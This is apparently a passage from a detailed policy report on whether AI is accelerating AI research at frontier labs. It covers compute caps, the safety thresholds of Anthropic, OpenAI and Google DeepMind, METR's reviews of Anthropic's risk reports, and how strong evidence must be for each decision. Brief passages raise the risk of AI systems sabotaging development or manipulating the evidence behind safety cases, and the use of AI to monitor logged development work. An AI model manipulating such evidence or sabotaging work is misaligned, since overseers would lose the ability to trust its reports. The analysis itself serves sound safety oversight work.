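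| Policy | Pace if AI did it alone | Pace if research computing power grew too |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.8x | 1.8x |
| Return research computing power to its old trend | 1.8x | 1.36x |
| Halve present research computing power | 1.41x | 1.41x |
| Stop using AI for research | 1x | 1.28x |

A rule that lets research computing power grow at its old rate has no effect in the middle column, because the company never exceeded that rate, but it removes more than half of the acceleration in the right-hand column. The effect of a moderate cap like this therefore depends on what caused the acceleration. A government willing to cut computing power below its present level has less need to know the cause, because halving computing power has the same effect in both cases.

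Stopping the use of AI for research would work better in either case than returning computing power to its old trend. But it would be much harder to enforce, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can check whether staff asked a model for help. Safety researchers would also lose AI's help.

A cap on training runs alone would leave much of the acceleration in place. If training runs stopped growing, progress would lose the third that comes from them but still run at two-thirds of 2.2, or about 1.5, times the old pace. The cap might slow progress more than this, because a company has to train a new model to benefit from many of its research discoveries. The AI Futures Project added this requirement to its model in 2026 and found that it made very rapid progress less likely. The change also lets the project estimate the effect of policies that reduce computing power. Barlark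 says the group has proposed caps on both research and training, which would also prevent a company from avoiding one cap by relabelling its chips.

These figures hold only if companies don't adapt to a cap. A laboratory with fewer chips would look harder for experiments that need less computing power, and AI could help it find them. The cap would then slow research by less than the formula predicts, especially if it lasted for years.

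Data on Anthropic's research computing power could settle much of the dispute. That computing power should have risen to roughly twice its old trend since October 2025 if Tadepalli is right, but stayed close to the trend if METR's 80% reflects faster staff alone. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate computing power and how much of their research is done by AI, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. This test also needs the figures for 2024 and 2025, because a snapshot can't show growth.

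## Safety thresholds that depend on AI speeding up AI research

AI companies test new models for dangerous abilities and try to have safeguards ready before a model could do serious harm. When AI progress speeds up, they have less time for both. For example, METR published a review of Anthropic's safety case on 5 November 2026, but it covered the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. If progress were twice as fast as before, models would improve as much in those four months as they used to in eight.

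AI can speed up safety research too, which makes up some of the lost time. But some of the best evidence that a model is safe comes from watching people use it. METR accepted that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of automating research partly because the public had used it for months without any credible report of it doing so. That kind of experience doesn't build up faster when models improve faster, so a company will have less of it each time it builds a successor.

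Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, gives two more reasons to worry about AI speeding up AI research. Faster research could make every other threat in the policy, including biological weapons and sabotage by AI systems, develop very quickly. AI might also by then be doing much of the analysis behind the company's safety case, so evaluators would have to consider whether it had manipulated the evidence.

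### What the three companies measure

Under Anthropic's policy, as revised in July 2026, there are two ways to cross the threshold for automated AI research. One is for its models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has two main conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate. The baseline is whichever is higher of the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without that help, over at least three generations of models.
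- It is plausible that the doubling is substantially due to AI automating research, as opposed to more staff or computing power, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

In the policy's example of doubling, a normal year's training runs use three times as much computing power and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together are worth a ninefold increase in scale. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold increase. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient. That is three normal years of improvement (3 × 3 × 3), so research has to go three times as fast. Greenblatt's formula attributes a larger share of progress to research, so it requires research to go only 2.5 times as fast. With no extra chips for experiments, labour has to accelerate about 7.4x under the policy's example, compared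 with 5.3x under Greenblatt's formula.

An earlier version of the policy described the threshold as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, but Anthropic (2026) ruled out that reading in April. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling everyone's productivity makes progress only 1.3 times as fast, not twice as fast as the threshold required.

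OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches "High" if its impact, compared with 2024, is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to severe risks.

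OpenAI's High threshold corresponds to at most about twice the parallel labour, because each researcher gains one colleague. Even if those colleagues were as useful as making everyone twice as fast, progress would speed up by only about 1.3x. The Critical threshold is a fivefold acceleration of progress, which by the same formula would take about 34 times the labour if computing power for experiments didn't grow. Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, lies between the two, so a company could reach High and still be far from it.

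Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also separates acceleration from automation. In the September 2025 version, a model reached the acceleration level if people had used it to make AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reached the automation level if it could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost. The framework doesn't quantify "substantially", so outsiders can't tell how close the company is to the acceleration level. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both levels as not reached, and puts the chance of a reported crossing by late 2027 at about 30%.

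| Threshold | Pace of AI progress it implies | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Up to about 1.3x | Stronger security |
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | 2x | Outside review, and progress on security and monitoring goals |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | No figure | Stronger security and a safety case |
| OpenAI, Critical | 5x | A halt to development until OpenAI has set adequate safeguards |

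OpenAI's Critical threshold has the strictest consequence. But *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that the framework never defines adequate safeguards, or how a superhuman research scientist differs from today's narrowly superhuman systems. It also objects that self-improvement was the only risk category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no outside evaluators. Google DeepMind updated its framework in April 2026. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the changes an improvement but says the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

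Anthropic's thresholds once had a stricter consequence. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger, under which the company would stop training a model that reached a threshold unless it could be sure of safety. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this rule with more flexible responses, and it now separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

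Under the industry-wide recommendations for automated research, a developer should be able to make a strong argument that even a leading state could not steal its models and cause a catastrophe with them, and that malicious insiders, including its chief executive, could not misuse them. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that standard unilaterally. Its plans include doing ambitious security research, logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for signs of trouble, and having at least one outside party review its risk reports. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic commits at this threshold to pursuing the relevant goals in its safety roadmap, which the policy calls public goals rather than hard commitments.

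Crossing the threshold might therefore change little in practice. Anthropic had launched the security research projects by April 2026, well before it thought it was near a doubling. The policy doesn't require a pause in development, though Anthropic says it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of 16 staff

Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy had a threshold for a model that could fully automate entry-level research at the company. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. The company said that confidently ruling out this level of capability was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

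The model had already mastered most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the main evidence was a survey of 16 staff. Anthropic relied on the same survey in its February risk report, where it argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, concludes that the survey could not support this claim.

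The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 45%, so that answer was a poor basis for concluding that replacement was very unlikely. METR suggested adding an option below 1%, or letting people give any percentage.

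Five of the 16 participants gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR criticised Anthropic for counting a missing answer as a no.

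Following up with only those five was a problem even if nobody pressured them. If a third of the staff misread the question, some of the other 11 probably did too, and might have raised their estimates if Anthropic had asked. Correcting mistakes in only one direction makes a survey look more reassuring than it should. METR saw summaries of the follow-ups and had no reason to suspect strong pressure, so it rated this a minor issue.

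The wording may also have influenced respondents. Anthropic called the questionnaire "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the level of safeguards that crossing the threshold could trigger. It told respondents at the top that their answers were one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The key question came under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Respondents worked for the company and knew which answer would be convenient for it.

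METR also thought 16 responses were too few. If the 15 people who answered had been a random sample of research staff, zero yes answers would be consistent with up to 18% of all research staff thinking the model met the threshold. A larger problem is that staff may all be wrong in the same way. METR's first trial found that programmers misjudged how AI affected their own work, and here respondents had to predict how well a new model would do with better software that nobody had built.

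METR's last major criticism was of Anthropic's argument, and it would have applied even if the survey had been perfect. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research. But if AI wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people still chose the direction of research, progress might become several times faster without full automation.

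METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, mostly because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report. METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and by then the model had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating any dangerous field. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. Some of the outside evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model, so METR's agreement doesn't show that Anthropic had enough evidence for its decision at the time.

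### From Mythos Preview to the August risk report

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, before METR had published its review of the older model. This time the company also looked at the trend in its capability index. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that the result depended on which model started the new trend. If it started with Opus 4.5, the index's growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, an acceleration of 1.86x. If it started with Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, or 4.28x.

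The second figure is more than twice the threshold, but it depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview itself, which came two months after Opus 4.6 and scored about eight points higher. A gain of that size used to take about six months.

Anthropic decided that the threshold had not been crossed because it attributed the jump to human researchers. According to a passage of the system card that andsoitis posted on Hacker News, the gain came from specific advances the researchers made without meaningful help from the AI models of the time. This is a good reason if it's true, because the threshold is meant to detect AI speeding up its own development. But only Anthropic had the information to judge whether it was true.

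Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covered newer models, including Mythos 5 and one identified only as Model 2. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic publicly concluded in the report that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into its products and that AI was making research significantly faster. However, the company did not yet believe research was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

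Anthropic was less sure in the private version that METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa also reports that METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

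METR was right about this. Anthropic's public statement wasn't false, because its best guess, 1.97, was below 2. But that is a gap of only 1.5%, and none of the methods for measuring acceleration is nearly that precise. Readers of the public version would have thought Anthropic was some way below the threshold, when the estimate in the private version meant it might already have crossed it.

It is also unclear whether the 1.97 refers to the speed of research or of overall progress. If it refers to research, overall progress would be about 1.65 times as fast by Greenblatt's formula, because larger training runs also contribute to progress. That would be well short of the doubling in Anthropic's policy. If it refers to overall progress, the company was almost exactly at the threshold. The word "overall" in the private report and METR's conclusion that a crossing was plausible both suggest the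 second reading.

Later figures didn't settle whether the speed-up was below 2x. Mowshowitz reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from late September, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x, and that the card for a Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smaller models, estimated about 1.7x. The Opus estimate is a lower bound, so it doesn't rule out a speed-up of 2x or more.

METR also did a shorter, preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member who tracks AI research capabilities (METR, 2026). METR ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. It wrote the first draft of the published summary, which Anthropic could then review and edit. An outside check like this can catch faulty reasoning, but it is less able to detect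 that the company left information out.

### METR's November review

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, as Anthropic had said. It also concludes that these models had plausibly already crossed what METR calls the early warning threshold.

The two conclusions are compatible because the threshold measures the speed of progress and is meant to give early warning while risk is still low. The harm a model could do depends on its abilities, whether it would try to cause harm, and the safeguards in place. If the pace of progress has doubled, dangerous abilities will probably arrive sooner, but that finding doesn't make today's models more dangerous.

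Anthropic moved closer to METR's view that week. According to Cotra, Anthropic said in the prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. A company selling shares has a legal reason to warn investors of anything that might go wrong, so Anthropic may have been more cautious in the prospectus than in the risk report. Cotra interprets METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy to mean that the company has already crossed the threshold.

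The case for Cotra's view is fairly strong. METR estimated that AI progress had sped up by 1.9x, which is close to two, and the interval extends well above two. The policy also requires only that AI plausibly played a substantial role. METR credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration, and even Tadepalli's 44% would arguably be substantial. The dispute over attribution therefore matters less for this threshold than for choosing which limits would work.

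The baseline is a better reason for doubt. METR compared the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and Brinsa notes that a slow stretch for Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger than it is. The policy calls for a comparison with the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic's best three generations of models improved 20% faster than the average for METR's baseline period, an acceleration of 1.9x would fall to 1.6x. METR's result also covers only well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to AI capabilities in general.

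Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. Brinsa, citing the Associated Press, reports that McCandlish thought AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but found it hard to determine by how much. He accepted that the redactions would make METR's work hard for outsiders to check. He defended them by saying that the missing details had commercial value and could help rival laboratories speed up.

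That defence has some force, because if faster AI development is dangerous, publishing a guide to it would undermine safety. But the same secrecy protects Anthropic from competitors and critics, and readers can't tell which purpose a particular redaction serves. More disclosure might not have produced agreement. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

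### What people have done because of acceleration

Anthropic has mostly responded by examining and reporting more. When it could no longer confidently rule out that a model had crossed its old threshold, it promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It published the report for Opus 4.6 in February, on the same day it said the model had not crossed the threshold. This is a sensible way to handle an uncertain measurement, because the company did the extra work without first having to settle whether a model had crossed the threshold. It later gave METR access to data on unreleased models, but none of these steps limits how fast the company develops AI.

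Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September 2026, when he named AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI as his first concern and asked the industry to slow down. Calls of this kind were already part of the debate when METR's finding came out, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) put the two together in its headline. Amodei's call is in obvious tension with his company's own acceleration. His position makes sense if he thinks that stopping alone would only give the lead to less careful competitors, but it also allows Anthropic to keep going for as long as everyone else does.

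The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, according to an article by the news site Transformer. It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, which would help with the problem of redacted evidence. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If AI progress stays at twice its old rate, AI would advance as much in those 18 months as it used to in three years.

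Congress could find out more without a new law. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and would like legislators to see METR's full report. They could then judge the evidence before deciding whether to impose limits, though they would have to keep that evidence from other AI developers.

### Whether action should depend on a number

The main argument for a numerical threshold is that a company has to choose it in advance. Without one, Anthropic could decide that each new model seemed manageable and continue, even if each generation arrived faster than the last. A number also lets outsiders hold the company to its commitment. METR could say that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold only because Anthropic had set a specific one. Outsiders can't make an equivalent argument about Google DeepMind's threshold, which relies on the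 word "substantially".

Measuring the pace of progress is also useful because it doesn't require guessing which ability matters most. Anthropic's models became too capable for its tests of autonomous work, and a survey of staff was a weak replacement. If AI speeds up research in a way nobody thought to test for, the speed-up should still appear in how fast the models improve.

But estimates of the acceleration come late. METR estimates that the faster trend began around October 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic's data were still compatible with either a little less than a doubling or more than a quadrupling, and METR didn't publish its estimate until November. A threshold that takes a year to confirm gives people little warning, particularly if progress keeps accelerating. OpenAI's requirement that a fivefold acceleration last for several months would also delay the warning, at a much more dangerous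 pace of progress.

If a government limits companies relative to their own past rates of progress, it can also end up restricting the slower one. Suppose one laboratory's models go from gaining 10 points a year on a capability index to 20, while a rival's go from 18 to 30. The first laboratory has doubled its pace and crosses the threshold. The rival has sped up by only 1.67x and doesn't, even though its models are improving 50% faster than the first laboratory's. A limit on the rate itself would avoid this, but it would need a common scale for models from different companies, and Anthropic's internal scores aren't directly comparable with public ones.

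Anthropic also has a lot of influence over whether its own models are judged to meet the threshold. It chooses the baseline, runs most of the benchmarks, decides what caused a jump and has changed the threshold's wording since February. The changes may all be improvements. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the definitions have become more specific, which should make them harder to reinterpret. But he also complains that the August report concedes several of his objections without changing its conclusions. A precise threshold is of limited use if the company can accept evidence against its position without acting on it.

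The hardest question is what should happen when a company crosses a threshold but risk still looks low. Stopping development over models that METR considers safe would be costly, and a company that expected to have to stop would have a strong incentive to report 1.97 as less than two. If crossing the threshold has no consequences, it isn't a constraint, and people will expect the same of the next one. Several smaller steps would reduce both problems. For example, a company might bring in outside reviewers at 1.5x, tighten its security at 1.75x and have to justify each larger training run at 2x. An error of 0.1 would then make one measure start slightly early or late, instead of determining the whole response. Anthropic's policy says that earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards may be sensible, but it doesn't set any for AI research.

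Competition limits what one company's thresholds can achieve. An Anthropic executive told TIME, in remarks quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This worry is reasonable, but every leading developer can raise it about the others. Anthropic has responded with commitments that apply only when it is confident that its relevant competitors are following the same standards. For acceleration, Anthropic would need to know how fast each competitor's research is accelerating, and the evidence METR found most informative about Anthropic's own pace is still secret.

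## How strong the evidence must be for each decision

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before is good evidence that progress has sped up, but it is not enough to determine whether the company has crossed its threshold of 2. How strong the evidence must be depends on the decision and the consequences of getting it wrong.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

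Anyone who wants to spend money on AI needs a credible lower bound on the benefit, to be confident that the gain will at least cover the cost. A rule-out claim needs a credible upper bound on the effect, because the danger is that the true effect is larger than the company thinks.

The same study can therefore be good enough for one purpose and useless for the other. Suppose an AI company has two decisions to make about its programmers. Their AI tools cost 5% of payroll, so the tools pay for themselves if uplift is at least 1.05x. The company also has a safety threshold at a coding uplift of 2x and wants to say that it is below it. It has two studies:

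- A trial finds an uplift of 1.25x, with an interval from 1.1x to 1.4x. But 30% of the programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI.
- A survey of all the programmers finds an average of 1.7x, with an interval from 1.5x to 1.9x. But people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

The trial is enough to justify paying for the tools. The programmers missing from the trial are the enthusiasts, who probably gain more than their colleagues, so the true average should be at least 1.1x. The survey isn't enough, because if these programmers overstate their speed by half, as those in METR's first trial did, the lower end of its interval falls to 1.0x and the tools may be a waste of money.

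For the safety claim, the survey is the better study. If people exaggerate, the true figure is probably below 1.9x. The trial's upper end of 1.4x looks more reassuring, but it leaves out the people most likely to have large gains. If the 70% who took part are 1.25 times as productive, the company's average reaches 2x when the other 30% are 3.75 times as productive:

$$0.7 \times 1.25 + 0.3 \times 3.75 = 2$$

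That is plausible, because the median respondent in METR's survey reported working three times as fast. If only 10% had refused, they would have to be 8.75 times as productive for the company to reach 2x, and the trial would be much better evidence that the company is below 2x. So it is worth calculating how productive the missing people would have to be to change the decision.

Together, the two studies suggest that uplift is between 1.1x and 1.9x, which answers both questions. But this depends on knowing which way each study is biased. Programmers who fear for their jobs might understate how much AI helps them, and the survey would then not give an upper bound. The trial's estimate would be too high to serve as a lower bound if programmers without AI had lost time reviewing the extra code from those with it.

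Better measurement can also lower an upper bound. When METR (2026) added longer tasks to its tests of what AI can do alone, the upper end of its interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. That matters a lot to someone trying to show that the model isn't dangerous, though it would hardly matter to someone deciding whether the model was useful.

How firm a bound must be depends partly on whether people would notice a mistake and whether they could undo it. Mukundan and colleagues want assessors to ask both questions about any consequential use of uncertain evidence.

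| Decision | What the evidence has to show | How firm it has to be |
|---|---|---|
| Buying AI licences | The gain at least covers the cost | Fairly weak evidence will do, since the buyer can cancel |
| Cutting staff | Those who remain can do at least the work that is needed | Firm, because rehiring is slow |
| Forecasting tax revenue | A central estimate with a range | Moderate, since forecasters revise it regularly |
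| Starting extra safety checks | It is plausible that a model has crossed a threshold | Weak evidence will do |
| Claiming that a model is below a threshold | The highest plausible value is below it | Firm, because the claim may justify leaving out safeguards |
| Capping computing power for research | Faster progress is dangerous, and the cap would slow it | Firmer the longer the cap lasts |

Studies that find no significant effect are easy to misuse. The UK business department's evaluation of Copilot found no evidence of higher productivity, but it barely measured productivity, so the result doesn't set an upper bound on the benefit.

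### The cost of being wrong

Bounds don't always settle a decision, because a threshold may lie inside the plausible range. A decision-maker then has to compare the losses from the two possible mistakes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. Adding safeguards causes a loss of 1 unit whether or not they are needed. If the model has crossed the threshold and there are no safeguards, the loss is 20 units. The expected loss without safeguards is therefore 0.1 × 20 = 2 units, so adding them is better even though they will probably prove unnecessary.

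The two options cost the same when the chance is 1/20, or 5%. More generally, if safeguards cost $C$ and prevent a share $e$ of a loss $L$, they are worth adding when the chance $p$ of a crossing satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{eL}$$

| Cost of safeguards | Loss without them | Share of the loss they prevent | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | All | 5% |
| 1 | 20 | Half | 10% |
| 1 | 5 | All | 20% |
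| 4 | 20 | All | 20% |
| 1 | 100 | All | 1% |

With a 10% chance of a crossing, the company should add safeguards in the first and last rows but not in the third and fourth. In the second row, whether it adds them makes no difference.

These break-even points show how precise the evidence has to be. The lowest answer available in Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6 was a chance below 50%. Every break-even point in the table is also below 50%, so even honest replies couldn't have shown whether more safeguards were justified.

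The example treats the 10% as known, but no uplift study produces such a number directly. If a study's 95% interval ends just below the threshold, that doesn't mean the chance of a crossing is under 2.5%, because the interval doesn't account for people missing from the study, exaggeration, or changes since the study. The loss of 20 also has to be an average, since most models that cross a threshold won't cause a disaster. An average may be a poor guide when nobody could recover from the worst outcome.

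The example also assumes that one party bears both the price of the safeguards and the harm from a catastrophe. In practice, a company pays for its own safeguards, while the public would bear much of the harm. If the company expects to bear only 5 of the 20 units, its break-even point is 20%, not 5%. With a 10% chance of a crossing, it would save money on average by leaving the safeguards out, even though society would lose. A company could therefore measure uplift perfectly and report it honestly, but still put too few safeguards in place.

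### How quickly evidence goes out of date

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the length of the software tasks AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. They measure length by how long a skilled person would take, and count a task as one a model can complete if the model succeeds half the time. At that rate, task length grows about 5.7-fold during a study that takes nine months from its first task to publication.

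METR's estimate of the trend has gone out of date. Its original data, released in March 2025, showed task length doubling about every seven months since 2019. Someone planning a nine-month study on that basis would have expected task length to grow only 2.4-fold by the time the study ended.

The trend is more reliable than the task lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If the 3.6-month doubling time is wrong by up to 10%, the nine-month increase is between 4.8-fold and 6.9-fold. But a consistent error in the human times could make the task lengths too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that equal multiples of task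 length aren't equal steps in difficulty. For AI, going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

A 5.7-fold increase in task length doesn't mean uplift rises 5.7-fold. If task length doubled every four months, as Anthropic reported, it grew eightfold in the year to March 2026. The median respondent in METR's survey thought the value of AI's help had grown by only about half over the same period.

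The gap exists partly because AI can pass a test without producing work that people would accept. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* found that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a coding benchmark's tests. Progress is also slower on work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

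The gap may be especially large for the real work of AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times what OpenAI measured and 41 times what Google measured. Some of that difference probably comes from comparing tidy test problems with messy real ones, but uplift is about real work.

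As AI improves, upper bounds go out of date much faster than lower bounds. If AI makes insurance clerks at least 1.1 times as fast in spring, it will probably do at least as well in autumn, provided that the work and the price of the tools haven't changed much. But better tools can raise the speed-up above an earlier upper bound. The top of the interval in METR's first trial was 0.98x, which seemed to rule out any average speed-up for experienced programmers on their own projects. In the trial that began later that year, the interval for returning programmers reached 1.61x.

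A claim that uplift is below a threshold should have an expiry date, because models keep improving. Suppose a study shows that coding uplift is at most 1.5x and the threshold is 2x. In his mid-2026 forecast, Daniel Kokotajlo assumed that the part of coding uplift above 1 doubles every five months. At that rate, the upper bound reaches 2x after five months and 2.7x after nine, so the claim would already have expired if the study was published nine months after its measurements. Kokotajlo's growth rate is partly a guess, but a company that wants to rely on an old study needs some estimate of how much its models have improved since.

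### Who gains from a high or low figure

An AI company has reasons to want both high and low estimates of uplift. A high figure helps it sell its products, attract investors and recruit staff, but near a safety threshold, a low figure helps it avoid extra costs and outside scrutiny.

The introduction to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the eightfold rise in code to show that AI is speeding up AI development, while the company's August risk report said that research was not yet going twice as fast. The two statements are compatible because, by Kwa's calculation, eight times the code makes research about 1.8 times as fast.

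A pattern of errors that all favour the company would be evidence that it has distorted a figure, whereas an incentive to do so is not. Anthropic's reports show some signs of such a pattern. In the Opus 4.6 survey, Anthropic followed up only the answers that suggested a threshold had been crossed, and it counted a missing answer as a no. Its public risk report later described a central estimate of 1.97 as less than two. None of this shows an intention to mislead, because people naturally check unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones. But readers should allow for similar errors in the next report.

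It is also hard to know what a company has left out. A company that tracks a dozen indicators can report only the three that favour it without saying anything false. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6 relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

OpenAI has a similar conflict. It had set a public goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026, and that month *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that OpenAI had met the goal, by its own measurements. OpenAI has an interest in meeting its goals on time, and also in calling the system an intern, since its High threshold refers to a mid-career research engineer, who is more senior. But the post also warns that overall progress probably won't keep up with the growth in code and experiments,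 which a company wouldn't stress if it only wanted to impress investors.

Evaluators have interests too. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have given it free access to their models. It could lose that access if it were too critical. But an organisation that studies the dangers of AI gets more attention when its findings are alarming. METR's record is reassuring on both counts, since it publicly called Anthropic's evidence for Opus 4.6 inadequate and published a trial in which AI slowed programmers down.

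Findings that go against the interests of whoever reports them deserve more weight. This applies less to Anthropic's warning in its share prospectus that it might soon meet its threshold, because companies have legal reasons to be cautious in a prospectus.

### Acting before the evidence is firm

Timing is part of the case for precaution. It took about a year to establish that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, and the next doubling might take less than a year. According to Mowshowitz's summary of METR's report, METR found no bottlenecks or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Few people would put much confidence in that extrapolation, but if it has even a modest chance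 of being right, a government that waits for firm evidence may get that evidence too late to use it.

One objection is that this reasoning can justify almost anything. If someone puts the loss at 1,000 units instead of 20, the break-even chance falls to 0.1%. No uplift study could show that the chance of a crossing is that low, so no study would change the decision. This is a fair complaint about arguments that rely on an enormous loss without justifying its size. It has less force when the loss is moderate and the safeguards are cheap, such as extra testing or better logs of what AI does inside a company.

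Another objection is that people who act on weak estimates will often be wrong, and others will stop listening to them. If a company adds safeguards whenever the chance of a crossing is 10%, the safeguards will be unnecessary nine times out of ten. The company can limit the loss of trust by saying in advance that it expects most of its precautions to be unnecessary, just as people don't regret buying fire insurance when they never have a fire. This justification is harder to make for a measure that puts people out of work or delays a medical treatment.

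Precautions can also cause the harm they are meant to prevent. OpenAI argues that automated research could help solve alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and build defences against dangerous AI. A ban on using AI for research would give up that help. This is a strong argument against a complete ban but a weak one against tighter security or outside review, which leave safety researchers free to use AI.

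Mukundan and colleagues would place the burden of proof on whoever relies on an uncertain inference, and would limit any use of an estimate that is justified in only part of the estimate's plausible range. This rule favours waiting when a government wants to restrict AI companies. But a company that goes ahead without safeguards is also relying on an inference, that its model is below the threshold. When neither choice is right across the whole range, the rule doesn't settle the choice, and the government has to compare the probabilities and consequences of each.

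It may not have to choose between acting and waiting. Suppose that the costs in the earlier example build up evenly over a year, and that a three-month study will show for certain whether the model has crossed the threshold. The expected costs over the year are then:

| Plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| No safeguards all year | 2 |
| Safeguards all year | 1 |
| No safeguards until the study is finished, then add them if needed | 0.58 |
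| Safeguards at once, then remove them if the study shows they aren't needed | 0.33 |

The last plan is cheapest because the company pays for three months of safeguards it may not need instead of risking three months without necessary ones. If it had to pay the full cost of the safeguards at the start, as it might for a more secure data centre, waiting for the study would be cheaper, at 0.6 compared with 1 for acting at once. A weak estimate is therefore a good reason to start measures that are cheap to stop, but a poor reason to start expensive, irreversible ones if better evidence is only months away.

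A restriction may be hard to remove even if it was meant to be temporary. Officials who lift it take the blame if something goes wrong, and established companies may come to like a rule that keeps out new competitors. Legislators can reduce this risk by making the restriction lapse unless they vote to renew it. If it lapses after a year, they would vote with evidence about models that didn't exist when they passed it.

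## Standards for measuring, reporting and checking

Readers can judge whether an estimate is strong enough for a decision only if its authors explain how they made it. Suppose an AI company has 400 research staff and a safety threshold at a doubling of the value of their work. It surveys them and publishes this:

> Research staff told us that our latest model gives them a productivity uplift of 1.6x. This is well below our threshold of 2x, so no further action is needed.

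The company may have reported the survey's 1.6x figure accurately, but a reader can't tell whether the conclusion follows from it. The table lists what the company should have stated, with the answers for this invented survey.

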